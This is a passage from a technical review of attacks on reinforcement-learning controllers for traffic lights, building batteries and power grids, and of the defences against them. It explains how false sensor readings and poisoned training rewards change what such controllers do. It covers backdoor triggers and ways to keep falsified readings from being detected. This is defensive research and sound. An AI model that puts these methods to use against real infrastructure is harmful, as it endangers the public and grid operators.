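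In simulation, false data from a single vehicle raised total delay by up to 68.1%. I-SIG alone reduced delay by 26.6%, so at worst the false data left delay 23.4% higher than without I-SIG (0.734 × 1.681 ≈ 1.234).

One fake vehicle could have such a large effect because the roadside computers were too slow for the full calculation, so by default the system planned only two stages ahead. It gave priority to plans that served every vehicle within those two stages. A fake vehicle that appeared to arrive late could therefore change the plan for everyone else.

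A second weakness appeared when some vehicles had no transmitter. I-SIG used the other vehicles' reports to estimate where those vehicles were, and a false report could make it infer a long queue that did not exist. Chen and colleagues tested this with traffic counts from a real intersection. When half or three quarters of the vehicles had transmitters, a continuous attack nearly tripled the total delay. Queues in the left-turn lanes spilled over and blocked the lanes beside them. During the jam in one run, about 22% of vehicles needed more than seven minutes for a trip that normally took half a minute.

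Chen and colleagues assumed that every message carried a valid digital signature. A signature shows which device sent a message, but the device can still report a false position.

### A battery that charges at the wrong time

Many of a building controller's sensors are connected to a network that an attacker may be able to enter. *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah, 2024) tested how false readings could affect a controller for demand response, which means adjusting electricity use to relieve the grid. In the simulation, the controller decides every hour how much to charge or discharge the battery of one residential building. Its 31 inputs include the weather, forecasts, electricity prices and the charge in the battery, and most come from real measurements in California.

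The researchers scored electricity consumption relative to the same building without the controller. The score was 0.88 without an attack, a saving of 12%.

Their first attack changed the readings just enough to make the controller choose any action other than its original one. It changed about 99% of the controller's actions but raised the score only to 0.91. If the best action is to charge the battery, charging it slightly faster or slower makes little difference.

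Another attack trained a second agent to find the worst possible action for each hour, then falsified the readings until the controller took that action. Consumption rose to 3.27 times the level without a controller. However, the attack changed temperature readings by several degrees at every step, which would be easy to notice.

The researchers' own method, the bifurcation attack, is designed only to make the controller discharge when it should charge, or the reverse. They changed each input by at most 0.05. They had scaled most inputs to run from 0 to 1, so this limit was 5% of an input's range, or 2 °C for an outdoor temperature that varies by 40 °C over the year. Against a controller that could choose any charging rate, the attack reversed 95.7% of decisions and raised the score to 1.24. The same attack without the new method reached 1.02.

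A controller with only 20 fixed charging levels was much harder to mislead. The bifurcation attack reversed 26.1% of its decisions and raised its score to 0.96, so it still saved some electricity. The two controllers also used different learning algorithms, so Broda-Milian and colleagues trained a third that used the second controller's algorithm but could choose its charging rate freely. Under a weaker attack, the third controller's score rose by 0.104, compared with 0.025 for the controller with fixed levels. This suggests that the fixed levels made the controller harder to mislead. They barely reduced its normal performance. The comparison is imperfect because the third controller needed a different reward and 80 times as many training episodes.

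The weaker attack was meant to avoid detection. It changed most inputs by no more than 3% of their range and left solar generation and the time unchanged. A statistical test that compared a year of false readings with the true ones found no significant difference, but the same test clearly distinguished the two when applied to the changes from one hour to the next. The attack calculates each false reading separately, so consecutive readings vary more than real weather does. An operator would find the attack harder to detect, because the test compared the false readings with the true ones, and an operator has only past data. An attacker could also try to make the false readings smoother.

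The researchers also tried a black-box attack like the one in Cologne, in which the attacker trains an imitation of the controller on its past inputs and actions. This attacker had to change inputs by about 13% of their range to cancel the saving from the controller with fixed levels, well above the 3% at which false readings became statistically detectable. Unlike in Cologne, knowing the controller's parameters helped the attacker a great deal. The controller has 31 inputs that can move in either direction, so it isn't obvious which changes will reverse a decision.

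### Falsified temperatures and a falling voltage

Attackers can also use false temperature readings to increase the load on the grid. Anjana B., Maiti and colleagues (2024), in *Learning-Enabled Adaptive Voltage Protection Against Load Alteration Attacks On Smart Grids*, simulated a standard test grid with 14 nodes (buses) and networked heating and cooling units. The simulated attacker falsified temperature data so that the units drew more power.

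In one example, the attack added 4 megawatts of demand at one bus during the daily peak. The grid's automatic control responded as it would to ordinary demand, by raising generation. This kept the frequency within its limits, but the voltage at that bus collapsed within seconds.

Conventional protection reacted too slowly. When the voltage V falls below a limit V_min, the protection system disconnects the affected lines after a delay of

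t = 0.5 / (1 − V / V_min) minutes

If the voltage is 10% below the limit, the delay is five minutes. Even at zero volts, it is half a minute.

Anjana B. and colleagues therefore trained a defending agent to adjust the voltage limits continuously, so that the protection could act in time. They trained it against an attacking agent that chose the false temperatures. The attacker tried to maximize, and the defender to minimize, a payoff that rose with the extra power demand and with the attacker's success in avoiding the existing protection.

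In a test on a real-time simulator, the trained defender kept the voltage at about 100,000 volts, while conventional protection let it fall to zero. The researchers call the 100,000-volt level operational, but it is only half the rated voltage.

They also argue mathematically that the game has an equilibrium, and that a defender at this equilibrium can mitigate any attack. The argument depends on the shape of the payoff function, and it doesn't prove that 500 training episodes produced such a defender.

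The defender can also raise false alarms. The researchers added noise to the power demand at seven levels, and at two of them the defender triggered the protection before the attack began. They consider this rate low, but each false alarm would disconnect working power lines.

The defender had one advantage over the traffic controller in Cologne because it observed voltages and power flows, which the attacker could influence only by changing the actual load. The traffic controller had only the reports.

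### Training for the worst reading

A designer can also prepare a controller for false readings by training it with them. This is the max-min problem of robust reinforcement learning, for an attacker who can change only the readings:

max over π of min over δ of E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ], with aₜ drawn from π(· | sₜ + δₜ) and |δₜ| ≤ ε

The controller chooses its action from the false reading sₜ + δₜ, but the reward and the next state depend on the true state sₜ.

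For example, suppose a controller can give the next green light to the north or the east approach. The reports show 12 cars in the north and eight in the east, but an attacker may have added up to ten cars to the north count. A green light for the north clears 12 cars if the report is accurate and two in the worst case. A green light for the east clears eight in both cases, so the max-min policy chooses the east.

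The cautious policy always clears eight cars. A green light for the north clears twelve if the report is accurate, but only two if an attacker has added ten cars to it. If p is the probability that the attacker has done so, the green light for the north clears 12(1 − p) + 2p cars on average, which equals eight when p is 0.4. The cautious policy therefore clears more cars on average only if more than 40% of such reports are false.

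In a real system, designers can't calculate the worst case so easily. One common method alternates between training an attacker against a fixed controller and training the controller against a fixed attacker. Broda-Milian and colleagues tried this on their battery controller. The controller trained this way lost less performance under every attack they tested, but used more electricity in normal operation. Under white-box attacks, this extra consumption cancelled the benefit, so they generally advise against the method for that case. The method was more useful against their black-box attack, where it cut the increase in consumption by more than half. They suggest the method may make sense for a large energy-storage site, where a successful attack could affect the whole grid.

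The attacks used in training may explain part of the loss in performance. The training adversary could change the outdoor temperature by 16% of its range and the electricity price by 52%, far more than the 3% used in the attack that was hardest to detect. A controller that has learned to rely so little on prices can't make full use of correct ones.

*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the effects of false observations add up over a sequence of actions. If the attacks used in training are too strong, the task becomes impossible and the controller learns nothing useful, but if they are too weak, it doesn't become robust.

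Other methods train the policy to choose similar actions for similar readings. According to *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025), Zhang and colleagues proved in 2020 that the more similar a policy's actions are for similar readings, the less an attack can reduce its performance. This approach suits errors of half a degree, which usually don't change the best action, but it suits the Cologne attack less well because a traffic controller should respond to ten more cars if they are real.

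### What a certificate guarantees

A controller that resists the attacks its designers tried may still fail against a new one. Researchers have therefore developed certificates, which are proofs that the expected total reward can't fall below a certain value under any falsification within the budget. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) reviews several ways to obtain them. A 2020 method by Lütjens and colleagues considers all true states that could have produced a reading. It calculates a lower bound on each action's Q-value over these states, then takes the action with the highest bound. The traffic example above applies the same idea to a single decision.

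Another method, randomized smoothing, adds random noise to every reading before the controller uses it. If the noise is large compared with the falsification, the controller receives much the same mix of readings with or without the attack, so its behaviour can't change much. For normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, an attack of total size D can change the probability of any outcome by at most

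2Φ(D / 2σ) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 2 °C and the attacker shifts one reading by 1 °C. The probability of any outcome then changes by at most 0.20. If the total reward lies between 0 and 100 and averages 80 without an attack, it must still average at least 60.

The guarantee weakens quickly as the attack continues. The total size of several shifts is the square root of the sum of their squares, so 16 shifts of 1 °C have a total size of 4 °C. The probability can then change by up to 0.68, and the guaranteed average drops to about 12. More noise would strengthen the guarantee but make the controller worse at its normal job.

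An attack like the one in Cologne is much larger than this. An attacker who reports ten extra vehicles in each of two lanes at each of the 360 decisions in an hour makes 720 changes, with a Euclidean norm of about 268 vehicles. Noise on that scale would completely hide the real queues.

Li and colleagues tried to improve the guarantees by changing how the controller learns. They trained controllers to avoid risk, by maximizing

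(1/β) log E[exp(βX)] ≈ E[X] + (β/2) Var[X]

where X is the total reward and β is negative, so that policies with unpredictable results score lower. For example, with β = −0.1, a policy with an average reward of 80 and a variance of 100 scores about 75, while one with the same average and a variance of 20 scores about 79.

Controllers trained this way generally had higher guaranteed rewards than ordinary ones, especially when the attacker had a large budget. However, too much risk aversion made them overly cautious and lowered the guarantee again. Li and colleagues tested the method on standard benchmark tasks and on a problem about when to replace a machine, so its value for traffic lights or buildings is still unknown.

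### Checking reports against other sensors

Robust training and certificates limit the harm a false reading can do, but they don't show whether a reading is false. Checking that requires information the attacker doesn't control.

Some checks use only the reports themselves. Saleh and colleagues suggest rejecting queues that grow faster than is physically possible. If at most one car can join a lane every two seconds, its queue can't grow by more than five in ten seconds, so a sudden jump of ten must be false. An attacker can get around this check by adding two fake cars every ten seconds, reaching ten after 50 seconds. Chen and colleagues doubted that such checks would work against I-SIG, because an attacker can make a fake vehicle move normally.

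They proposed a comparison with sensors that belong to the road operator, such as cameras or the vehicle detectors that many cities have already buried at the stop line. With a second detector further up the road, the operator could count the cars that enter and leave a lane:

queue now = queue before + cars entering − cars leaving

If 30 cars enter a lane in five minutes and 28 leave, the queue has grown by two. If the reported queue has grown by 12, ten of those cars don't exist. This check works no matter how slowly the attacker adds false cars.

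But counting errors also add up. If the upstream detector misses one car in 50 on a road with 600 cars an hour, the count is off by 12 after an hour, more than the ten fake cars. The operator would have to reset the count regularly, for example whenever a camera shows an empty lane. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Saleh and colleagues tested their proposed checks. Saleh and colleagues point out that such tests should include an attacker who adapts to the defence.

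*Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026), which studies how to keep small drones apart when satellite positioning is unreliable, treats safeguards during operation as either a complement to robust training or a substitute for it. The traffic-light example shows how the two can complement each other. Suppose the detectors catch any report that is off by more than three cars. If the north reports 12 cars and passes the check, at least nine are real. Since only eight cars are waiting in the east, even the max-min policy now gives the north the green light, and its caution no longer leads to a worse choice when the report is honest.

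## Altered rewards in a recorded training set

In offline, or batch, reinforcement learning, a controller learns its whole policy from a fixed set of records. A company can train a heating controller this way on last winter's records, without experimenting on its tenants. Anyone who can edit the records before training can influence what the controller learns. Such edits cause behavioural drift, whereas the false traffic reports caused only deviation.

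Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, showed that an attacker can change how a reinforcement-learning controller behaves by editing only the rewards in its recorded training data. Earlier research on data poisoning had dealt with classifiers and bandits (simple learners whose choices don't affect the next state).

### The smallest change that works

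Each record contains a state s, an action a, a reward r and the next state s′. The learner uses the records to estimate transition probabilities and rewards. P̂(s′ | s, a) is the fraction of times that action a in state s led to s′, and R̂(s, a) is the average reward recorded for action a in state s. The learner then calculates the policy that would be best if these estimates were exact.

In this white-box attack, the attacker chooses a target policy π†, which names one action for every state, and looks for the rewards r that teach this policy while staying as close as possible to the original rewards r⁰:

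minimize ‖r − r⁰‖ subject to

R̂(s, a) = average of r over the records with state s and action a

Q(s, a) = R̂(s, a) + γ Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) Q(s′, π†(s′))

Q(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) + ε for every state s and every other action a

The first condition describes how the learner averages rewards, and the second gives the Q-values of a controller that follows the target policy. The third makes the target action better than every alternative by at least ε, which rules out ties. In most of the experiments, ‖r − r⁰‖ is the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of squared changes. The problem is convex, so standard software can find the solution that minimises ‖r − r⁰‖.

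The target policy can match the original policy in most states. If it differs only in a rare state that the attacker can bring about later, that state acts as a backdoor trigger.

### Four rewards in two states

Ma and colleagues illustrate the attack with two states, A and B. In each state, the controller can stay or move to the other state. Staying earns a reward of 1, moving earns 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. The training set contains four records, one for each action in each state.

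A controller that always stays earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. If it moves once and then stays, it earns 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, which is 1 less.

The attacker wants the controller to move every time, and wants moving to be worth at least 1 more than staying. The smallest change to the rewards that achieves this lowers both rewards for staying from 1 to 0 and raises both rewards for moving from 0 to 1. Constant moving is then worth 10, and staying once before moving again is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.

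| Action (same in A and B) | Clean reward | Clean Q-value | Poisoned reward | Poisoned Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 1 | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Move | 0 | 9 | 1 | 10 |

Four changes of 1 have a Euclidean norm of √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2. In each state, the advantage of 1 for staying must become an advantage of 1 for moving, a shift of 2. Splitting this shift evenly between the two rewards gives the smallest norm because squaring gives larger changes more weight. If the attacker changed only the rewards for moving, by 2 each, the norm would be √8, or about 2.8. The policy has changed completely, so the drift measure W(s) is 1 in both states.

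The attacker can teach any target policy in this way if the numbers of states and actions are finite and every action occurs at least once in every state in the data. The attacker can choose a positive Q-value ε for the target action in each state and 0 for every other action, then calculate the rewards that produce these values. Each reward equals the action's Q-value minus the discounted value of the next state. The best action in every state has a Q-value of ε, so the target actions need a reward of ε − γε and all others need −γε. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, these rewards are 0.1 and −0.9. They work for any transition probabilities because every next state has the same value.

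This construction proves that the attack is possible, but it isn't the cheapest. In the two-state example it would cost about 2.7 instead of 2. The lowest possible cost depends on how much worse the target policy is than the best one. Ma and colleagues measure this with

Δ = max over s of [ best Q⁰(s, a) among the other actions − Q⁰(s, π†(s)) + ε ]

where Q⁰ is the Q-value on clean data, and Δ is 0 if the result is negative. They prove that the Euclidean cost lies between

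½ (1 − γ) Δ √n and ½ (1 + γ) Δ √T

where T is the number of records and n is the number of records for the rarest combination of state and action. In the example, Δ = 10 − 9 + 1 = 2, so the bounds are 0.1 and 3.8. Both are proportional to Δ, which means that a slightly wasteful policy is cheap to teach and a disastrous one usually costs more. The attacker can calculate Δ from the clean data before changing anything.

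A larger data set can increase the total change an attacker has to make to the rewards, but no single reward has to change by more than ½ (1 + γ) Δ. Collecting more records therefore doesn't force the attacker to make each change more noticeable.

An attacker can sometimes change a controller's behaviour by altering a single reward. In a small maze, the controller normally took a long route around cells with a penalty of 10. The attacker wanted it to take a shorter route through two of them, and this time minimized the sum of the changes instead of the Euclidean norm. The solution raised only the reward for the action "up" in the goal cell, from 0 to 3.27. Because the controller stays in the goal cell after it arrives, the altered data implied a reward of 3.27 at every step from then on, and the extra reward from arriving sooner outweighed the two penalties.

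### Reward changes that leave the policy alone

Designers also change rewards for legitimate reasons. In potential-based reward shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell analysed in 1999, they choose a number φ(s) for every state and replace each reward with

r + γ φ(s′) − φ(s)

Potential-based reward shaping adds γφ(s′) − φ(s) to the reward for each step from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount factor and φ assigns a number to each state. This can help a controller learn faster, for example by rewarding each step towards a distant goal. When the discounted rewards are summed over a sequence of steps, the added terms cancel except for −φ of the starting state. All Q-values in a state therefore fall by the same amount, so the best action doesn't change.

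Ma and colleagues applied shaping to the two-state example with φ = 10 in both states. The reward for staying became 1 + 9 − 10 = 0, and the reward for moving became 0 + 9 − 10 = −1. The Q-values became 0 and −1, so staying was still better by 1, and the learner reached these values in one round of calculation.

Shaping changed all four rewards by 1, so its Euclidean size was 2, the same as the attack's. An auditor who measured only how far the rewards had moved from a clean copy couldn't tell shaping from the attack. They would have to calculate the best policy for both sets of rewards and compare the results.

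### A vehicle with a new destination

The second learner in the study is a linear quadratic regulator, a standard controller for systems whose next state is a linear function of the current state and action. Ma and colleagues simulated a vehicle moving on a flat plane. The state is the vehicle's position and velocity, and the controller chooses a force every tenth of a second. The reward falls with the squares of the vehicle's distance from the origin, its speed and the force.

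The training set contained 400 records of the vehicle under random forces. A controller trained on the clean data drove the vehicle to the origin. The attacker made it stop near the point (0, 1) instead by altering the rewards. The change had a norm of 0.73, compared with 112.94 for the original rewards, which is a typical change of about 0.04 to rewards with a typical size of 5.6. When the attacker minimized the sum of the absolute changes, altering 10 of the 400 rewards was enough.

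The controller's policy has the form

force = K × state + k

The attack barely changed K, but it moved k from almost zero to (−0.01, 1.35). The controller still corrected position errors as strongly as before, but relative to the wrong point. At a height of 1 with no velocity, the vertical force is −1.35 × 1 + 1.35 = 0, so the vehicle stays there. A single test drive would have revealed the wrong destination, which someone glancing at the rewards would probably have missed.

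The attacker can't teach this controller every policy. The controller's force is always a linear function of the state, so it can't learn to push left near a wall and right everywhere else. Many linear policies are also impossible to teach, because the learner always fits the loss (the negative of the reward) with a quadratic function in which errors never reduce the loss and force always increases it. It then computes the best policy for that function, whatever rewards the attacker writes.

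For example, suppose a room's temperature error s becomes 0.9s + a after an hour, where a is the heating or cooling. The best policy then has

K = −0.9 γX / (R + γX)

where R > 0 is the weight on energy use and X ≥ 0 reflects the cost of temperature errors. K must lie between −0.9 and 0. An attacker can make the controller aim for the wrong temperature or respond sluggishly, but can't make it heat harder as the room gets warmer.

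### Poisoned records without rewards

Some controllers learn from records that contain no rewards, only the inputs sent to a machine and the measurements that followed. Russo and Proutiere (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks against Data-Driven Control Methods*, studied one such method, virtual reference feedback tuning. The engineer specifies how the finished system should respond, for example how quickly it should reach a new setpoint. For each recorded measurement, the method calculates which setpoint would have produced it if the system already responded that way, and the error eₜ between that setpoint and the measurement. It then chooses the controller parameters θ that best reproduce the recorded inputs uₜ from these errors:

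minimize (1/N) Σ (uₜ − K_θ eₜ)²

The simulated attacker could alter both the inputs and the measurements, within a total budget for each, and tried to make the resulting controller fit the clean data as badly as possible. The researchers recorded 512 time steps of a flexible transmission, which they tested with a single pulse in one version and a random signal in the other. The table gives the share of 512 simulations in which the poisoned controller made the system unstable. The budgets are percentages of each signal's norm.

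| Change to inputs | Change to measurements | Unstable, pulse | Unstable, random signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 5.7% | 0.8% | 75.2% |
| 20% | 1% | 47.1% | 0% |
| 20% | 5.7% | 1.6% | 88.9% |

Altering measurements alone caused instability in at most 0.2% of cases in any setting, although the attacker's budget was much smaller for measurements than for inputs. With the random test signal, altering inputs and measurements together caused the damage. The results for the pulse are erratic, probably because the attacker was maximizing the fitting error, not trying to cause instability.

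Russo and Proutiere recommend strictly checking the recorded inputs, which should be fairly easy because the operator sent those inputs and can log them separately. Random noise amounting to 20% of the inputs did little harm, so a controller can withstand ordinary recording errors and still be vulnerable to carefully chosen ones.

The researchers also tried to teach the controller a particular set of parameters. The parameters moved quickly towards the attacker's chosen values, but the machine's response to a new setpoint hardly changed. Comparing parameters can therefore exaggerate drift, which is a reason to measure drift by the controller's actions.

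### Planning for the worst true reward

If the rewards may be false, a defender can ask what the true ones could have been. Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the attacker made the smallest Euclidean change that gave the target policy its margin. This narrows down the possible true rewards, and the defender chooses the policy that does best under the worst of them:

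max over π of min over R of ρ(π, R)

Here ρ is the discounted total reward multiplied by 1 − γ, and R ranges over all rewards that the attack would have turned into the ones the defender received.

For example, a controller makes a single choice between three heating programmes, X, Y and Z, whose true rewards are 2, 7 and 1. The attacker wants X to have the highest reward by a margin of 1, so that the controller chooses it. The smallest change that achieves this is to raise X's reward by 3 and lower Y's by 3, so the defender receives rewards of 5, 4 and 1.

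The recorded rewards are 5 for X, 4 for Y and 1 for Z. An attacker who wants to save effort stops once X leads by the required margin of 1. Y trails X by exactly 1, so the attacker may have lowered it, but Z trails by 4, so the attacker had no reason to change it. The true rewards must therefore be 5 − α for X, 4 + α for Y and 1 for Z, where α ≥ 0 is the amount by which the attacker raised X and lowered Y. The defender doesn't know α, but choosing X and Y with equal probability cancels it out and gives an average reward of 4.5. In this example α is 3, so without the defence the controller would choose X and earn 2, whereas with the true rewards it would choose Y and earn 7.

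In tasks with many states, a similar calculation guarantees that the defended policy earns at least as much under the true rewards as under the poisoned ones. The defender needs only an upper limit on the attacker's margin. If the limit is too low, the defence fails completely. A defender who assumes a margin of at most 0.5 finds no programme within 0.5 of X, concludes that nobody has changed the rewards, and chooses X. An attacker can exploit this by using a larger margin, but must then change the rewards more. If the limit is too high and nobody has attacked, the defence can reduce performance. If 5, 4 and 1 were the true rewards, mixing X and Y would earn half a point less than choosing X.

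The guarantee also depends on the attacker making the smallest change that achieves their goal. Suppose they change the rewards to 5, 1 and 4 instead, a change of size 7.3 or so rather than 4.2. The defender now suspects Z, mixes X and Z, and earns 1.5, less than with no defence. Even when the attacker makes the smallest change, the defended policy can do worse than the target policy in some environments.

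Banihashem and colleagues tested the defence in small simulated environments. In one with four states, the defended policy scored 0.03, compared with 0.34 for the best possible policy and apparently −0.42 for the undefended one. The last figure is uncertain because the paper's caption seems to swap the undefended policy's scores under the true and poisoned rewards. In two larger environments, with nine and 18 states, the defended policy also clearly outscored the target policy as long as the assumed limit was high enough.

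Adding random noise to the rewards after the attack weakened the defence, because actions no longer trailed the target by exactly the margin. Allowing a wider tolerance helped, but when there was no noise, it also made the defence flag actions that the attacker had not touched. The method also assumes that the defender knows the transition probabilities, that the number of states is finite, and that every policy keeps visiting all of them, conditions that few real buildings meet.

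### Separate training and a vote

*COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) assumes only that the attacker can alter a limited number of trajectories, where a trajectory is one continuous recorded run, such as a day of heating. The attacker may completely rewrite the states, actions and rewards in those trajectories, for any purpose.

COPA divides the trajectories into separate groups and trains one policy on each. A fixed rule assigns each trajectory to a group using only its own contents, so changing one trajectory can't move the others to different groups. In operation, all the policies vote on each action. Adding or removing one trajectory affects only one policy, which can at most switch its vote from the leading action to the runner-up. So K additions or removals can't alter the decision if the leading action is ahead by more than 2K votes.

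For example, if 35 of 50 policies vote to turn the heating on and 15 vote to leave it off, the lead is 20 votes. Adding or removing up to nine days in total cannot change the decision. Altering a day counts as removing one and adding another, so altering up to four days cannot change it either.

The guarantee means that the action would have been the same with clean data, but the action may still be a poor one. If the records cover a year, each of the 50 policies learns from only about seven days, and some may have no data from a hard frost. The guarantee also does not cover an attack that makes tiny changes to every trajectory, as the main attack on the vehicle did to its rewards, because COPA counts every altered trajectory, however small the change.

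Wu and colleagues tested the method on the Atari games Freeway and Breakout and on a simulated motorway. Using more groups generally gave stronger guarantees. Counting votes over several consecutive steps helped in Freeway, where the right action rarely changes from one step to the next, but mostly did not help in Breakout or the motorway simulation.

COPA can also calculate a lower limit on the total reward by following every sequence of actions that the altered votes could produce. That works only if the same action in the same state always has the same result, which isn't true of a building exposed to the weather. Both guarantees require a fixed list of possible actions, so they don't cover a valve that can open to any position.

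### Corrupted records since 2025

Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, removed some of these restrictions with differential privacy, a technique for hiding the influence of individual records by adding noise during training. If a few altered records can hardly change the trained policy, they can hardly change its reward either. For total rewards between 0 and b, one version of the guarantee is

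J_poisoned ≥ e^(−c) (J_clean − b d)

where J is the expected total reward, and c and d are smaller when the noise hides the altered records better. For example, with b = 100, J_clean = 80, c = 0.5 and d = 0.01, the poisoned policy must still earn about 48 on average. The method works with continuous actions and with environments that contain chance.

In experiments, a defence that adds noise during training guaranteed that performance would fall by no more than half with up to 7% of the training data poisoned, compared with 0.008% for COPA. In a year of hourly records, 7% is about 613 hours and 0.008% is less than one. Losing half the performance could still be unacceptable in a heated building, and the added noise can make the policy worse even when the data are clean. The guarantee is also an average over many noisy training runs, so a single controller may do worse.

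Theoretical work often limits the share of corrupted records in a similar way. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) allows an attacker to inspect the whole data set and change any records, up to a fixed share below one half. It also points out that offline learning needs data coverage, meaning enough examples of the behaviour the controller should learn. A low overall share of corrupted records can still be harmful if they include the only nights on which anyone used the backup heater.

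Other recent studies test how well different training methods cope with bad data, but offer no guarantee. *Conservative Offline Robot Policy Learning via Posterior-Transition Reweighting* (2026) gives less weight to recorded actions whose consequences look atypical. With several kinds of corruption combined, standard training lost 12.9 percentage points on one set of simulated robot tasks and 17.8 on another, while the reweighted training lost 6.8 and 9.8.

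*Drift Q-Learning* (2026) tested a learning method of the same name on data collected with 20, 30 or 40% of the actions replaced by random ones. The new method did best at every level on a task with a robot arm and a cube. In a maze, an older method, ReBRAC, did better at the lower levels, but the new method overtook it at 40%. The most robust method can therefore depend on how corrupted the data are, which an operator may not know.

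Xu and Chen (2025), in *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, report that even algorithms designed for corrupted data fail when observations, or several parts of the records at once, are wrong. They changed training to favour parameters that can shift slightly with little effect on the error. This consistently improved two established algorithms under both random and deliberate corruption.

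Random actions and noise do not represent the attack by Ma and colleagues well. The attack does not change any recorded action or its consequence, so a method that looks for atypical consequences cannot detect it. A simpler check would often work better. If the reward is calculated with a formula, as in the single-room heating example, the operator can recalculate it from the stored energy and temperature readings and compare the result with the recorded reward. To avoid detection, an attacker would then have to falsify those readings as well.

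## Altered rewards while the controller is learning

Unlike a controller trained on a fixed, recorded dataset, one that learns during operation generates its own data through its actions. An altered reward can therefore change its later actions and, through them, the data it collects. An attacker can exploit this, but has to choose each change while the controller is learning, without knowing what it will do later.

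In the heating example, the controller had just learned to turn the heater on at 20 °C, because its estimates were −3.2 for "on" and −3.35 for "off". Suppose it does so, uses one kilowatt-hour and keeps the room at 20 °C. With the correct reward of −1, the estimate for "on" becomes −3.2 + 0.1 × [−1 + 0.9 × (−3.2) + 3.2] = −3.268, so heating still looks better. An attacker who wants the heater off has to push this estimate below −3.35. To push it to −3.40, for example, the attacker must lower the reward by (3.40 − 3.268) / 0.1 = 1.32, where 0.1 is the learning rate.

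The next time the room is at 20 °C, the controller leaves the heater off and the room cools to 18 °C. The correct reward for that hour lowers the estimate for "off" to about −3.67, so the controller heats again the time after that. One false reward therefore causes one cold hour, and the attacker has to keep altering rewards to have a lasting effect.

### How large the changes must be

*Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) studies how large the reward changes must be and how long an attack takes. The attacker can add any amount between −Δ and Δ to each reward of a Q-learner. A non-adaptive attack chooses the amount based on the current state, the action and the next state. An adaptive attack also uses the learner's current Q-table, which the attacker can read.

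The main example is a row of five positions with a goal at the right end. Each move gives a reward of −0.1, and reaching the goal gives a reward of 1. The best policy is always to move right, but the attacker wants the learner to move left at the left end, where a wall keeps it in place.

With a discount factor γ of 0.9, moving right from the left end has a value of 0.385. Hitting the wall once and then moving right has a value of −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.385 = 0.2465, so the attacker has to overcome a gap of 0.1385.

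Zhang and colleagues prove that the attack can eventually shift each Q-value by at most

Δ / (1 − γ)

This is the effect of adding Δ to every reward for ever. At best, the attacker raises one action's value by this amount and lowers the other's by the same amount. Here 1 / (1 − γ) is 10, so the attack can't close the gap if 20Δ is less than 0.1385, which means Δ below 0.0069. The full result has four thresholds:

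| Limit on each change | Result | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Below Δ₁ | The learner eventually finds the best policy | 0.0069 |
| Below Δ₂ | The attacker can't keep the target policy in place, but the learner may not find the best one | 0.0069 |
| Above Δ₃ | A non-adaptive attack works | 0.132 |
| Above Δ₄ | A fast adaptive attack works | 1 |

Δ₁ depends on the state where the best action has the smallest lead over the next best, and Δ₂ depends on the state where the target action is furthest behind. Δ₃ is (1 + γ)/2 times the gap the attacker must overcome, which is 0.95 × 0.1385 here. The researchers found Δ₄ by simulation.

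The theory doesn't determine whether an attack will work when the limit is between 0.0069 and 0.132. In simulations, attacks succeeded at a limit of 0.1, so keeping it below Δ₃ doesn't ensure protection. The guarantee below Δ₁ also requires the learning rate to shrink over time in a particular way, so it doesn't cover the heating controller, whose learning rate is fixed at 0.1.

### Why watching the learner helps

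A simulated non-adaptive attack with a limit of 0.2 left the learner off target for an average of 9,430 of the first 100,000 steps. With the fast adaptive attack and a limit of 1, the average was 30.4 steps. The different limits make this comparison unfair, but a higher limit helped the best non-adaptive attacks only slightly. At a limit of 0.1, adaptive attacks did no better than non-adaptive ones. Seeing the Q-table therefore mainly helps an attacker who can also make large changes to the rewards.

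The difference in speed comes from exploration. A non-adaptive attacker has to wait until the learner happens to visit the states where the attacker wants a different action. The simulated learner chose randomly between two actions 10% of the time, so it moved against its preferred direction 5% of the time. The probability of five such moves in a row is about one in 3.2 million.

An adaptive attacker can temporarily reward the learner for moving towards a target state. In Zhang and colleagues' method, the attacker first teaches the desired action in the target state furthest from the start, then moves on to the next target state without undoing what the learner has already been taught. In tests on rows of three to 12 states, with reward changes limited to 2, the time needed for an adaptive attack grew in proportion to the number of states, while the time for the best non-adaptive attack grew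 roughly exponentially.

The researchers also trained an attacker with reinforcement learning. When it started from scratch, it did not teach all the target actions in any of four tests, probably because it rarely found the states that mattered. It did better when it started from the hand-designed method, and in one test on a 10 × 10 grid it needed about 500 steps instead of 1,000.

*Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extends the idea to neural networks whose parameters the attacker doesn't know. In its experiments, an adaptive attack did much better than a greedy one under the same limits on each change to the rewards and on the total change.

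As a defence, Zhang and colleagues suggest designing rewards so that the best action leads by a wide margin. This helps if the attacker can change each reward by only a fixed amount. Multiplying all rewards by ten widens the margin, but it doesn't help if the attacker falsifies the energy meter, because the effect of the false reading also grows tenfold.

### Changing the environment instead

An attacker can also change the effect of an action without altering the reward signal. Suppose someone opens a window whenever the heater comes on. The thermometer and the meter are both correct, but the controller learns that heating hardly warms the room. Recalculating the rewards from the stored readings would expose a falsified reward, but not this attack.

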